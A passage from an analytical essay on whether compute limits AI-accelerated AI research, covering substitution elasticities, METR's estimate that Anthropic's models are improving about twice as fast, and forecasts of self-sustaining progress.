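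Whether compute also becomes the bottleneck depends on how easily research labour and compute can replace each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 and equal weights, 100 times as much research labour raises research effort sixfold. The extra copies also make the shortage of compute worse, because 1% more compute now raises research effort by 0.72%, up from 0.50%. If the new researchers also have better taste, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, they get more from each chip, which eases the shortage slightly. Research effort then rises about 10.7-fold, and 1% more compute raises it by 0.68%.

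Taste is also worth more when labour is plentiful. In the same example, a multiplier of 2.3 raises research effort by about 50% with the original labour but by about 80% with 100 times as much. If the elasticity were above 1, which existing estimates don't rule out, extra labour would instead make compute less of a bottleneck.

The main evidence from inside a laboratory is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as measured on the company's version of an index of general capability. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analysed, and it is 1.4 when other companies' models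 are included.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli's objection concerns compute for trying out ideas rather than compute for training models. If research compute grows in step with researchers' productivity, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55% of the combined gain to labour and 45% to compute. Applying this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI gives 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to compute.

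A weakness of the calculation is that it assumes compute doesn't get more expensive as the company uses more of it. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI would deserve the full 80% if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. The summary also includes an Anthropic researcher's remark that ideas and compute are the bottlenecks, and code no longer is.

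*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Research could still depend heavily on compute. Barlark relays Tadepalli's explanation that Anthropic can simply scale up its research compute, and a company that keeps buying chips may never discover how much a shortage would slow it down. The cause of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy because, as Cotra explains, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that AI, rather than more compute or other inputs, plausibly caused it.

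Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into existing forecasts. In one model of how AI will develop, the chance that improvements in taste alone would set off ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better taste could make progress sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips across most of the plausible range of assumptions, but only if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

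These forecasts assume that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as it does on a single chip. The ranking of models hardly changes when the budget falls from 40 hours to 10, but this is weak evidence about results on a cluster of 100,000 chips, where some problems appear only at full scale. Models are also given the problem in each task, so the tests don't measure how well they choose problems. If models remain worse at choosing problems than at solving them, people who choose well will become more valuable as the rest of research gets cheaper, because each choice will direct many more experiments.
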